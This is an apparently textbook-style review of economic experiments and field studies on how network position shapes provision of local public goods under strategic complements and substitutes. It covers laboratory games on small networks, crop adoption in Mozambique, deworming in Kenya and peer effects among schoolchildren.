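Chen, Lane and McDonald (2025), in *Endogenous network formation in local public goods*, studied players who differed in their production costs or in how much they valued the good. Chen's registered plan (2023), under the same title, was for 304 students at two universities and 12 treatments. Participants formed core-periphery networks, broadly as Kinateder and Merlino's 2017 theory predicts, and came somewhat closer to equilibrium as they repeated the game. But they often produced more and formed more links than predicted, which sometimes reduced efficiency. Chen and colleagues suggest that provision in real networks is concentrated because people who differ sort themselves into different roles. On that view, who provides is less arbitrary than in a model of identical players.

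### Choosing links under complements

Under complements, links and effort reinforce each other, because a player with more neighbours does more, and a player who does more is a more valuable neighbour. Hiller showed in 2017 that the equilibrium networks in such a game are nested split graphs, in which players with more links never do less than players with fewer.

Horvath and Jia (2024), in *The impact of social status on the formation of collaborative ties*, used a version with five players and δ = −0.1. It has three equilibrium networks: no links, a star and all possible links. In the units used here, everyone does 1 without links and 1.67 when all are linked, while in the star the centre does 1.46 and each spoke 1.15. The centre does the most, as in the local public good, but here it also earns the most, at 26.58 points. The spokes have little reason to maintain the star, because each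 earns 12.51 points, barely more than the 12.50 a player would earn alone.

In the experiment, groups played for 40 periods and did not form any of the equilibrium networks. They created too few links, as in an earlier study by Horvath, and put in more effort than was individually best given their links. A reward of 6 points for each incoming link raised effort further but had no significant effect on the number of links. It also increased the share of links that both players paid for, although one payment would have been enough.

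The same kind of reward thus transformed the local public good game but left efficiency almost unchanged under complements. A likely reason is that an efficient star requires one player to accept the role of provider, and the reward makes that role attractive. The efficient outcome under complements instead requires all ten possible links, and rewarding the player who receives a link does not directly benefit the player who pays for it.

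## Laboratory experiments on fixed networks

In experiments on fixed networks, the experimenters draw the network and assign people to positions at random, so a player's actions cannot affect how many neighbours they have, as they might if players chose their own links. The experimenters also set the payoffs, so they know whether the actions are complements or substitutes.

### One set of networks, two games

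Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, ran both kinds of game on the same three networks of five people, A to E. In the first, B, C and D form a triangle, A is linked to B, and E is linked to D. The second lacks the link between B and D, which makes it a line from A to E. The third has that link but lacks the one between C and D, so it branches at B, which is linked to A, C and D, and D is also linked to E.

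In the substitutes version, the best-shot game, participants earned 100 points if they or a neighbour provided the good, and providing it cost 50. In the complements version, participants earned 50 points for staying out, or 33⅓ points for each neighbour who joined if they joined themselves, so joining was worthwhile only if at least two neighbours joined.

In the main experiment, 240 students in Innsbruck each played 40 rounds of only one version of the game. Within each pool of ten students, the computer drew new groups of five and new positions every round. Participants given full knowledge saw the network and their position in it before choosing.

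| Share of rounds in which the person was active | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle network, complements | 4% | 75% | 73% | 75% | 5% |
| Triangle network, substitutes | 95% | 9% | 68% | 11% | 91% |
| Line, complements | 1% | 4% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Line, substitutes | 91% | 15% | 67% | 17% | 94% |
| Branched network, complements | 1% | 13% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Branched network, substitutes | 93% | 5% | 94% | 18% | 92% |

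In the triangle network, B and D, who have three neighbours each, were active three quarters of the time under complements and about a tenth of the time under substitutes. A and E, with one neighbour each, were active much more often under substitutes than under complements. C was usually active in both games, under complements because its two neighbours were active too, and under substitutes because they both relied on it.

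On the line, too, the number of neighbours is not enough to predict who free rides. B, C and D all have two neighbours, yet under substitutes C provided four times as often as B and D. This is the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 that the theory predicts for a line of five when substitution is strong. Participants took time to find it, and C's rate of provision rose from 53 per cent in the first 20 rounds to 81 per cent in the last 20.

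Under complements, the only equilibrium on the line and the branched network is for nobody to join, so neither network can show an effect of position. People with one neighbour never gain by joining, so their neighbours can't expect them to join. The same reasoning then applies to each person in turn, from the ends inwards, until nobody joins.

### Safe under substitutes, efficient under complements

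Each network has several equilibria under substitutes, some with two providers and some with three. In all three networks, participants settled on the equilibrium in which A, C and E provide. About 88 per cent of individual choices matched it, and all five members of a group played it 37 per cent of the time in the first half of the experiment and 68 per cent in the second.

This equilibrium is less efficient, earning the group 350 points in total compared with 400 when only two people provide, but it is safer. Suppose B and E are the only providers in the triangle network. If B stops, A, B and C all lose access to the good. If A, C and E provide and one of them stops, only that person loses access, because B and D each have a second provider. Bramoullé and Kranton's condition for stability, that every free rider has at least two providers, therefore selects the equilibrium that people played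 in the triangle network and the line.

In the branched network, D's only neighbour who provides is E. Another equilibrium, in which D provides and E does not, also has three providers. Participants chose the one in which E provides, even though E has fewer neighbours than D. Charness and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the symmetrical look of A, C and E in the drawing.

Under complements, the triangle network has two equilibria, one in which nobody joins and one in which B, C and D do. A member of the triangle earns 50 points by staying out. Joining earns 66⅔ points if both of the other members join, 33⅓ if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Joining therefore earns at least as much on average as staying out only if each of the others joins with a probability of at least three quarters. In the experiment, they joined at almost exactly that rate.

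That average combines three pools in which members of the triangle joined more than 80 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds with a fourth in which they joined 11 per cent of the time. The finding that people choose the efficient equilibrium under complements therefore depends on three of the four pools.

Charness and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to who gains from a change of equilibrium. Under complements, nobody is worse off in the efficient equilibrium than in the inactive one. Under substitutes, moving from three providers to two requires somebody who was free riding to start providing, so people in different positions prefer different equilibria.

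### Knowing only the number of neighbours

Other participants learned how many neighbours they had but not which network they were in. They knew only that the triangle network had a probability of 20 per cent in some sessions and 80 per cent in others, and that the remaining probability was split equally between the other two networks.

| Share of choices to be active | One neighbour | Two neighbours | Three neighbours |
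|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, triangle network unlikely | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Substitutes, triangle network likely | 93% | 60% | 10% |
| Complements, triangle network unlikely | 2% | 18% | 44% |
| Complements, triangle network likely | 2% | 31% | 51% |

Under substitutes, theory predicts a single equilibrium with a threshold, and participants came close to it. People with one neighbour should provide and people with three should not. For people with two neighbours, the prediction depends on how likely the triangle network is. When it is unlikely, two times out of three they have a neighbour who has no other links and will therefore provide, so they should not provide themselves. When it is likely, they are usually in position C, next to two people with three neighbours each, and have to provide for themselves. In the last ten rounds, 78 per cent of people in this situation provided.

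Under complements, activity also rose with the number of neighbours, but much of it was unsuccessful. When the triangle network was unlikely, the only equilibrium was for nobody to join, and by the end almost everyone stayed out. When it was likely, there was also an equilibrium in which everybody with two or three neighbours joined, but participants did not reach it. In the last ten rounds, only 4 per cent of people with two neighbours and 15 per cent of those with three joined.

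To test whether even slight uncertainty would prevent coordination, Charness and colleagues ran the complements game with 40 more people and a 95 per cent chance of the triangle network. At first, participants joined about as often as with full knowledge. By the last round, the estimated rate for people with three neighbours had fallen to 39 per cent, compared with 69 per cent under full knowledge. Limited knowledge can therefore make the better equilibrium harder to reach under complements.

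### More links and larger groups

Two further experiments used only complements. In the first, 120 people played on three new networks, each with one link more than the originals. With full knowledge, all four pools reached the efficient equilibrium in the network with six links. The other two networks had five links. Three of the four pools coordinated in the one with a triangle, and two of the four in the one with a circle of four.

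The network with the triangle also shows that degree alone does not fully predict activity under complements. Three people in it have two neighbours each. Two of them belong to the triangle and were active about 64 per cent of the time. The third was active only 19 per cent of the time, since one of that person's neighbours had no other links and so never had a reason to be active.

The second experiment placed 180 people in groups of 20. They saw a map of the network and knew how many neighbours they had, but not their own position on the map. All three networks had the same two equilibria. Either nobody joins, or everybody with at least two neighbours joins.

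| Share of choices to join | One neighbour | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 links, no triangles | 3% | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| 27 links, no triangles | 3% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 27 links, some triangles | 7% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Groups struggled to stay active with 20 links but had no trouble with 27, probably because the reward for being active was larger. In the efficient equilibrium, a person with two neighbours can expect 55.6 points from being active in the network with 20 links and 66.7 in the first network with 27, while being inactive always earns 50. With 20 links, the gain is only 5.6 points, and a few people dropping out is enough to erase it. Activity was dying out by the end of two of the three sessions with 20 links. Triangles had no statistically significant effect here, though nearly everyone was already active, so there was little room for improvement.

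### Who provides in a four-person star

The best-shot game offers only two choices. Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2012), in *Network structure and strategic investments*, tested Bramoullé and Kranton's game of perfect substitutes with a much finer scale, on all six ways of connecting four people. In the version in their 2011 working paper, 300 participants in Utrecht could invest any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The target was 1. Groups and positions stayed the same for 20 rounds on each network, and everyone saw all investments and payoffs after each round. The averages below leave out the first five rounds.

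| Network and position | Neighbours | Average investment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, centre | 3 | 0.34 | 65.5 |
| Star, spokes | 1 | 0.56 | 24.0 |
| Triangle with a fourth person attached, best-connected corner | 3 | 0.33 | 53.7 |
| Same network, other two corners | 2 | 0.34 | 34.9 |
| Same network, fourth person | 1 | 0.56 | 23.4 |
| Line, middle | 2 | 0.39 | 43.0 |
| Line, ends | 1 | 0.51 | 25.3 |
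| Circle | 2 | 0.36 | 37.5 |
| Circle with one diagonal, on the diagonal | 3 | 0.30 | 47.4 |
| Same network, other two people | 2 | 0.37 | 32.5 |
| Everyone linked | 3 | 0.29 | 41.0 |

Within every network, people with more neighbours invested less, although the best-connected person in the triangle invested almost as much as the other two. People with more neighbours also earned more, and the person at the centre of the star earned nearly three times as much as a person at the end of a spoke.

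The averages are nonetheless far from either of the star's equilibria. The three spokes invested an average of 0.56 each, which alone gave the centre well over the target. The centre would have gained by investing nothing, but it invested 0.34 on average. Given that investment, each spoke should have invested 0.66, so the spokes also invested too little.

Groups reached an exact equilibrium in only 2.4 per cent of cases across all networks and 4.7 per cent in the star. That is still far more often than chance would produce, since only two of the roughly 104 million possible combinations of investments in the star are equilibria. Allowing each person an error of 0.1 raises the figure for the star only to 5.8 per cent. Groups that reached an equilibrium in the star always reached the one in which the spokes provide and the centre doesn't, rather than the one in which the centre provides for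 everybody.

Rosenkranz and Weitzel also looked for groups that stayed in one exact equilibrium for at least three rounds. They found five such runs, four in the star and one in the circle with a diagonal. In all five, every free rider was linked to at least two full providers, as the stability condition requires, though five runs is a small sample.

Individuals chose correctly more often than groups reached equilibrium. In the star, 29 per cent of choices exactly filled the gap that the neighbours had left, or were zero when there was no gap. A group is in equilibrium only when all four people choose correctly, so a moderate rate of individual error is enough to make equilibrium rare. Rosenkranz and Weitzel suggest that their participants often behaved as though they knew only part of the network, although they could see all of it. Attitudes to risk, measured with a lottery and a questionnaire,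 explained none of the differences in investment.

Average profit rose from 34.4 in the star to 36.8 when two spokes were linked, and to 40.0 when one of those two was also linked to the third spoke. This supports the prediction that extra links are beneficial with this benefit function, but the effect weakened as investments fell towards the end of the experiment. In the last five rounds, only the difference between the star and the network with two extra links remained statistically clear.

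### When people care what their neighbours earn

The theory so far assumes that people want only to maximise their own payoff, but many also care about how it compares with other people's. Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Social preferences on networks*, argue that in the star this concern removes the equilibrium in which the centre provides, although one might expect it to make outcomes more equal, perhaps with the centre doing its share.

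In their model, a person's satisfaction is

U_i = π_i − (s/n_i) × A_i − (r/n_i) × B_i,

where n_i is the number of neighbours, A_i adds up the amounts by which neighbours earn more than i, and B_i adds up the amounts by which they earn less. A person is inequity-averse if s and r are both positive, and so dislikes being behind and also dislikes being ahead. Other values describe altruists, who value their neighbours' payoffs in either case, and competitive people, who mind only being behind.

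Suppose the centre of a star provides 1 and the four spokes provide nothing. Each spoke then earns c more than the centre, where c is the cost of a unit. At the target, the centre's marginal benefit equals c, so a very small cut barely changes its own payoff, but it lowers every spoke's payoff and narrows the gap. An inequity-averse centre will therefore cut back, however small s is.

The spokes fill the gap, and the arrangement unravels as it does after a small slip. Inequity-averse spokes fill it more readily because this also helps the centre. Rezaei and colleagues proved that this rules out any equilibrium in which the centre earns less than every spoke. They summarise the result as saying that the centre must earn more than the spokes, but strictly it must earn at least as much as one of them. When people care only a little about others' payoffs, the only remaining possibility is that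 the centre provides nothing and each spoke provides roughly the target.

The centre is then ahead, which it also dislikes, but it would give up a lot by helping. With the earlier benefit function, 2c√y, a little more of the good is worth only half its cost to a centre with access to 4 units. If the spokes provide 1 unit each, the centre starts to contribute only when r exceeds one third, so a mild dislike of inequality leads to the most unequal equilibrium.

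The argument depends on nested neighbourhoods, because the centre must have access to everything a spoke has. It also depends on who is in which position. An altruist in the centre may be willing to keep providing for everybody, and then the argument doesn't rule out any equilibrium. Rezaei and colleagues call preferences compatible when they suit people's positions in this sense. In a circle of four, no neighbourhood is nested in another, and weak concerns about others' payoffs don't favour any of the equilibria.

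### Investing in real time

To test this, Rezaei and colleagues used data from 120 students who played in Utrecht in 2008, on the same six networks and in pairs. The target was 12 units. Participants could change their investment at any moment and saw everyone's investments and payoffs, updated five times a second. A round ended at a random time between 30 and 90 seconds, and only the investments at that moment counted. Groups and positions changed after every round.

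In the star, 16 per cent of rounds ended exactly in the equilibrium in which the spokes provide, and 33 per cent ended within two units of it. No round ended exactly with the centre as sole provider, and in about 99 per cent of rounds the centre earned at least as much as at least one spoke. Exact equilibria were more than three times as frequent as in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment, probably in part because participants could watch and adjust, although they also had fewer amounts to choose from.

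These results cannot show that concern for others selects the equilibrium, because small disturbances and rare mistakes lead to the same prediction for the star. Pairs are a better test, because the earlier theory does not favour any particular division of the target, whereas inequity-averse people should split it equally. Of the 240 rounds in pairs, 32 per cent ended with exactly equal shares of the target and only 9 per cent with any other exact division. The prediction of equal shares failed when all four people were linked, as only one of 120 groups split the target equally, while 25 reached it with unequal shares.

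Rezaei and colleagues also estimated each person's concern for others from how they played. They classified 29 per cent as inequity-averse, 23 per cent as spiteful, 12 per cent as altruistic and the rest as other types. They then compared groups with compatible and incompatible preferences. The table gives the share of time after the first 30 seconds that groups with weak or moderate concerns spent exactly in the predicted equilibrium.

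| Network | Compatible preferences | Incompatible preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 40.1% | 22.7% |
| Star | 15.7% | 7.3% |
| Triangle with a fourth person attached | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Line | 10.5% | 2.2% |

Compatible groups did better in all four networks, though the difference was not significant in the triangle with a fourth person attached. They also settled on their final investments sooner. In the star, the advantage disappears if one counts outcomes within two units of the equilibrium (27.1 against 25.7 per cent). The star comparison also relies on only 12 incompatible groups.

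A more serious problem is that Rezaei and colleagues estimated people's preferences from the same rounds that those preferences are supposed to explain. Someone who stops investing whenever the neighbours are ahead will count as competitive because of that behaviour, and in the centre of a star the same behaviour moves the group towards the predicted equilibrium. Rezaei and colleagues point out that errors in classifying people would tend to hide a real effect, which is true of random errors but not necessarily of this kind. Measuring preferences in a separate task would have avoided the problem, but they decided against it because the sessions were already 80 minutes long.

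Concern for others did not make outcomes noticeably fairer or more efficient. Total investment stayed close to what it would be if people cared only about their own payoffs, and well-connected people kept their advantage.

### A centre that gives as much as the others

In *Cooperation and Expectations in Networks*, Caria and Fafchamps (2014) had farmers in India play a public good game once on a star network. A contribution by the centre reached more people and added more to the group's total payoff than one by a spoke. The centre gave as much as the average spoke, which seems at first to contradict the prediction that the centre free rides.

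This is an exception only if the payoffs make contributions strategic substitutes. In the standard public good experiment, each unit costs the same and brings the same return whatever the others give, so contributions are neither complements nor substitutes, δ is zero, and a selfish player gives nothing in any position. If the centre gives as much as the spokes in such a game, the result is evidence about generosity, not about how people respond to substitution.

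In the version published in 2019, Caria and Fafchamps explain that they designed the game so that both efficiency and equality should lead the centre to give more than the others. The centre gave only as much as the others, which is too little by that standard, so they do not treat its equal giving as a failure to free ride.

They also asked the farmers how much they expected the centre to give, and in some sessions they announced the average answer. Farmers often matched the announced figure, especially when contributing was cheaper, but the announcement did not raise contributions. Caria and Fafchamps conclude that people care about what others expect of them, which can keep contributions low in a group that expects little. In a game of substitutes, a centre might likewise keep providing because its neighbours expect it to, even though it would earn more by stopping.

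Links can also matter without affecting anyone's payoff. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz in which four people contributed to a good that benefited the whole group, and the network determined only who could see whose contributions. People with more neighbours gave no more or less than the rest. But groups gave 30 to 40 per cent more in the star and the fully linked network than in the line and the circle. In the star and the fully linked network, at least one person saw everyone and was seen by everyone.

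### Small groups and payoffs set by the experimenter

These experiments assigned participants to positions at random, so the differences in behaviour between centre and spokes are effects of position. Outside the laboratory, people with many contacts may also be richer, more sociable or better informed, and any of these could explain why they do more or less.

The drawback of this control is that the experimenters set the incentives. Rosenkranz and Weitzel's participants had a sheet listing what they would earn for combinations of their own and their neighbours' investments. They invested less when they had more neighbours, which is evidence of how people respond to substitutes, but we can't tell from it whether, or how far, one farmer's trial of a new seed replaces another's.

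Results from small groups may not carry over to larger ones, even when everybody has the same number of neighbours. Charness and colleagues cite a coordination experiment by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus in which each person had two neighbours. Closed groups of three quickly settled on the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, but circles of eight eventually settled on a safer one. The groups of 20 in Innsbruck played only the game of complements. The largest groups to play the game of substitutes in these three experiments had five members, so the experiments provide no evidence on how a person at the centre with dozens of neighbours would play it.

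The three experiments also tested only part of the theory. The best-shot game and the game with a target both involve perfect substitutes, and none of the experiments used a small δ, for which the theory predicts that the centre provides a little rather than nothing. Players in the complements game could only join or stay out, so the game could not show whether people's actions rise in proportion to their Katz–Bonacich centrality.

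## Evidence from farms, clinics and schools

A field study can measure how people respond when their neighbours do more, which gives the sign of δ. It can also measure how activity differs between well-connected and poorly connected people. Most field studies estimate the response, although the contrast between the centre and the spokes concerns the difference in activity.

Inferring who does most from how people respond to their neighbours requires assuming that people differ only in their network position. In an earlier example with substitutes and δ = 0.2, a centre that would do 2 alone did twice as much as each spoke. Someone who saw only the activity levels would have guessed that the actions were complements, while someone who knew δ but assumed that everyone was alike would have expected the centre to do least. Both mistakes are easy to make with real farmers, parents and pupils, because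 they differ in wealth, ability and interest.

### Why similar behaviour among friends proves little

Pupils who work hard tend to have friends who work hard. Complementarity would produce this pattern, but so would keen pupils choosing each other as friends, or friends sharing a good teacher. These other causes bias estimates towards complements, so they exaggerate complementarity where it exists and can hide free riding.

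People also influence each other. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, because each person's behaviour partly reflects the group's. Two linked pupils with δ = −¼ each do 4/3. In the data, they look the same as two pupils who ignore each other and each do 4/3 on their own.

Data on friends of friends can reveal the sign of δ. In the earlier star example, one spoke came to want more for itself, as a pupil might whose parents hired a tutor. This affected the other spokes only through the centre. They did slightly more whether δ was positive or negative, so their change alone does not reveal its sign. Dividing the change in one of these other spokes by the change in the centre gives −δ, which is 0.2 when δ = −0.2 and −0.2 when δ = 0.2.

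Researchers rarely observe such a change directly, so they compare pupils whose friends' friends differ in, say, their parents' education. They use those differences to predict the friends' results at school, then check whether the predictions are related to the pupils' own results. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin set out this method in 2009, and de Melo (2011) applied it to Uruguayan primary schools in *Peer effects identified through social networks*.

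The method needs pairs of pupils who share a friend but are not friends themselves, so it fails in a group where everyone is linked to everyone else. It also fails if the background of a friend's friend is related to the pupil in some way other than through the shared friend. For example, if pupil A chose B as a friend, and B chose C, because all three care about school in ways the survey did not record, then C's educated parents are a sign of A's own enthusiasm.

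A different problem arises when the game has several equilibria, because a study could then get the sign of δ right and still find no ranking by position. For example, suppose a hundred villages each have a star network with δ = 1, and the centre provides in half of them while the spokes provide in the rest. The centre and each spoke would both provide 0.5 on average, but the substitution would still be visible because the centre provides nothing wherever the spokes provide.

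### A new crop in Mozambique

Trying out a new crop is a local public good, like the fertiliser trial in Bramoullé and Kranton's example. In *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, Bandiera and Rasul (2006) found an inverted-U relationship between farmers' decisions to adopt a new crop and the number of adopters among their family and friends. Farmers were more likely to adopt as that number rose from a low level, and less likely as it rose further.

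Knowing a few adopters seems to encourage a farmer to adopt, as under complements, while knowing many seems to discourage it, as under substitutes, so no single δ describes the pattern. A researcher who fitted a straight line would find a positive or negative slope depending on how many adopters most farmers in the sample knew.

Free riding could explain the falling part of the curve. A farmer with many growers among friends and family can wait a season and see how they get on, without risking a field. Bandiera and Rasul also found that farmers with better information about the crop were less sensitive to other people's choices, which suggests that farmers learn from each other. But the growers' information may have been discouraging, in which case a farmer who stays out has learned that the crop is worth little and isn't free riding. Or farmers may have expected many sellers to push down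 the price. That would make adoption a strategic substitute with a negative externality, as in output competition, and would not involve free riding either.

Following the same farmers for longer would help separate these explanations. Those waiting for others' results should adopt once good results are in, whereas those who have heard bad news should not.

The farmers chose their own friends, so here too similarity may explain why friends made related decisions. Decisions were more closely related among family and friends than within networks based on religion. This counts against explanations such as weather or prices, which affect everyone in an area, but it doesn't rule out similarity, because friends may well be more alike than people who share a religion.

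If the curve does reflect how farmers respond, well-connected farmers might be the keenest to adopt at first and the most reluctant once the crop has spread. When a tenth of farmers grow it, a farmer with 20 contacts knows two growers on average, and a farmer with five contacts usually knows one or none. When half of farmers grow it, the averages are 10 and 2.5.

### Deworming drugs in Kenya

Researchers can avoid the problem of similar friends if chance decides whose friends are exposed to something new. Kremer and Miguel, in *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), studied a programme that gave deworming drugs to pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya where more than 90 per cent of pupils had intestinal worms. The programme divided the schools into three groups by assigning every third school on an alphabetical list to the same group, which is close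 to a random draw. The first group started in 1998, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001.

In 2001 the researchers asked 1,678 parents from the second and third groups which friends and relatives they talked to, and where those people's children went to school. Parents named about ten contacts with children in primary school, of whom two on average had children at another school that had started the programme in 1998 or 1999. Among parents with the same number of contacts with children at programme schools, only the draw determined how many of those contacts had children at schools that had started early.

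Each additional contact a parent had at an early school lowered the chance that their children took the deworming drugs in 2001 by 3.1 percentage points. Overall, 61 per cent of the parents had a child who took them. The negative effect looks like free riding, because a child is less likely to catch worms if other children have taken the drugs. Kremer and Miguel attribute three quarters of the social benefit of treatment to this reduced transmission.

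The infection data rule this out as the main explanation. One more contact at an early school lowered a child's chance of a moderate or heavy infection by only 0.3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Infection also had little to do with who took the drugs. Living near early schools cut such infections by 23 points but take-up by only 2, so take-up fell about 0.09 points for each one-point drop in infection. Lower infection therefore explains only about 0.03 points (0.3 × 0.09) of the 3.1-point drop in take-up. If infection affected take-up more than five times as strongly, it would still explain only 0.15 points.

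This is because worms spread through soil and water, not directly from person to person. A child benefits when the children who use the same fields and the same stretch of Lake Victoria take the drugs, but few of them belong to the families that the child's parents named. The public good therefore spreads through a different network from the one in the survey.

Parents apparently did pass on their disappointment with the drugs to friends. Each additional contact at an early school raised the share of parents who called the drugs "not effective" by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of 12 per cent. The drugs do kill worms, but children soon pick up new ones. Better-educated parents had expected the most and reacted the most strongly. Among parents in the third group who had completed primary school, the share who considered the drugs "very effective" fell from 59 to 45 per cent within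 months of the drugs reaching their own school.

Contacts of contacts provide a sharper test. In the estimate that includes both, a direct contact at an early school lowered take-up by 4.4 points and a contact's contact lowered it by 4.7. If people reacted only to what their friends did, the effect at two steps should be positive and equal to the square of the effect at one step, or about 0.2 points. As in the star, this holds for both complements and substitutes. A large negative effect at two steps fits neither, but would be expected if bad news spreads from contact to contact. The two-step estimate relies on school averages, because the survey didn't cover the contacts' own contacts individually.

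Deworming may not be a strategic substitute. If the damage to a child's health rises in proportion to the number of worms, removing some of them brings the same benefit whatever other families do, and δ is zero. Treatment by others would reduce the value of the drugs if the damage rose faster than that, and increase it if the damage rose more slowly. Kremer and Miguel assume the proportional case, which agrees with their earlier estimates, although those were too imprecise to detect much curvature. On that assumption, parents who refuse the drugs would do so even if nobody else took them, so treatment is underprovided because parents ignore the benefit to others, not because they free ride. The response to a small fee suggests that parents put little value on treatment. In schools that charged one, 18 per cent of the parents surveyed had a child who took the drugs, compared with 75 per cent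 where treatment was free.

### Well-connected parents in the same data

The Kenyan estimates also show how far the response can be from the ranking. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives the difference that one more contact makes, depending on where the contact's child goes to school:

| School of the contact's child | Difference in the chance of taking the drugs |
|---|---|
| The parent's own school | +1.9 points |
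| Another school, started in 2001 | +3.2 points |
| Another school, started in 1998 or 1999 | +0.1 points |
| A school outside the programme | +1.2 points |

Only the gap of 3.1 points between early and late schools comes from the experiment. Parents with more contacts were generally more likely to accept the drugs, but Kremer and Miguel attribute this non-experimental pattern to sociable parents having had a better opinion of the drugs to begin with. A comparison of well-connected and isolated parents would therefore show higher acceptance among the well-connected, even though exposure to the programme through friends made parents less likely to accept the drugs.

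Without randomisation, the usual estimates would also have had the wrong sign. A parent was 8.5 points more likely to take up the drugs where take-up among the other parents at the school was ten points higher, which looks like strong complementarity. For each contact at an early school whose children had taken the drugs, a parent was also 4.2 points more likely to call them "very effective". The total number of contacts at early schools, which the draw determined, had no such effect. Parents who care about their children's health probably have friends who do too, which would bias these estimates upward. Bandiera and Rasul also had to rely on choices that farmers and their friends made for themselves, so the same bias may have raised their estimates. It would more easily explain the rising part of their curve than the falling part.

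Kremer and Miguel also simulated the spread of a hypothetical product that was better than people expected, to test whether it mattered which school received it first. Across 30 opportunities to adopt, starting with the best-placed school instead of a random one changed total take-up by less than 0.01 per cent. Information spread quickly, and contacts between schools were largely mutual, so no school's position was much like the centre of a star network.

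### School results and centrality

The best-known field evidence on network position comes from a game of complements. In *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education*, Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou (2009) asked whether pupils with higher Katz–Bonacich centrality, which counts walks of every length, did better at school. They used an American survey from 1994–95 in which pupils named up to five boys and five girls as best friends. The main analysis covers 11,491 pupils in 181 separate friendship networks and measures performance with an index of grades in mathematics, science, and history and social studies.

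In their model, a pupil's best reply is

effort = μ × number of friends + φ × the sum of friends' efforts,

where φ is −δ, so a positive φ means complements. The pupil's results are this effort plus a part that depends on the background of the pupil and the friends. In equilibrium, effort equals μ/φ times the pupil's centrality, in the version that leaves out the initial 1.

Both μ and φ were positive and statistically significant. A one-standard-deviation increase in centrality was associated with an improvement in school results of about 7 per cent of a standard deviation, compared with 17 per cent for parental education. The figure for the number of friends alone was only 2.1 per cent and barely significant, which supports the idea that indirect links matter. Two other measures of position, one based on how close a pupil is to everyone else and the other on how often the pupil lies on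 the shortest path between others, had no detectable effect. When Calvó-Armengol and colleagues counted only the friends who had named the pupil, the effect of centrality fell from 7 to 5.6 per cent.

The estimate of φ, 0.57, cannot be compared directly with the values of δ used so far. The pupils had 5.5 friends on average, and in a network that dense, with each link counted as 1, the rounds of reactions converge only if the complementarity is below about 0.18.

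The model also assumes part of the result. Its μ term makes a pupil with more friends work harder even if φ is zero, so well-connected pupils would have better results without any strategic complementarity. The 7 per cent effect is implied by the fitted equation and depends on the μ term as well as on φ.

μ and φ can be told apart only if some pupils' friends have more friends than other pupils' friends do. In a circle, everyone has two friends, each of whom also has two, so a response to having friends can't be distinguished from a response to what those friends do. In the star, the centre's friends have one friend each and a spoke's friend has four, so the two responses can be separated. All the friendship networks in the sample met this condition.

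Calvó-Armengol and colleagues addressed similarity among friends by comparing pupils only with others in the same network, and by adjusting for motivation, self-esteem, parental care and many other characteristics. Comparing within networks removes the effect of anything all members share, such as a good school. But if able pupils attract more friends within their network, the results would still be biased in favour of the finding, unless the survey measured the traits that attracted those friends.

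They also left out 18 networks with 473 pupils, about 9 per cent of the networks, because the estimated complementarity there was too strong for the model to guarantee a single equilibrium. The pupils they dropped were similar to the rest, but the result applies only to networks in which the theory gives a clear prediction. When they estimated the complementarity separately for each network, its strength varied widely. It tended to be greater in denser networks, until about 60 per cent of possible links were present.

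The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. A 2005 draft by Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou, *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education and Crime*, put it at 34 per cent of a standard deviation, nearly five times the figure that Calvó-Armengol and colleagues published in 2009. The published work therefore supports the view that central pupils do modestly better, but this evidence is less secure than the activity rates from laboratory networks, where experimenters placed people at random.

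### Random groups and changing friendships

Hahn, Islam and colleagues, in *Teams, Organization and Education Outcomes*, ran an experiment in primary schools in Bangladesh. They recorded who was friends with whom, divided the pupils into groups at random and gave them individual and group assignments. Groups did best when their members had high Katz–Bonacich centrality or scored high on the key-player measure. Most of the effect came from the leading members, and weak members did little harm. The centrality of a group's members also affected how well individual pupils did.

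Because the researchers allocated pupils to groups at random, central pupils couldn't pick good partners, which removes one of the main doubts about the American study. But the researchers did not randomize centrality itself. Children with many friends may have them because they are clever, confident or helpful, and such children would improve a group even if nobody's effort depended on anyone else's. So the experiment shows that central pupils are good to have in a group, but only suggests that their position is the reason.

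All of these studies take the network as it was when the researchers recorded it. In *Effects of Disruptive Peers in Endogenous Social Networks*, Santavirta and Sarzosa (2025) use records of who names whom but allow for social connections to change. This matters for any comparison of people by their position in the network. If children drop a friend who becomes disruptive, that child will appear on the edge of the network in a later survey. A researcher could then easily conclude that having few friends makes children disruptive, when the disruption came first.
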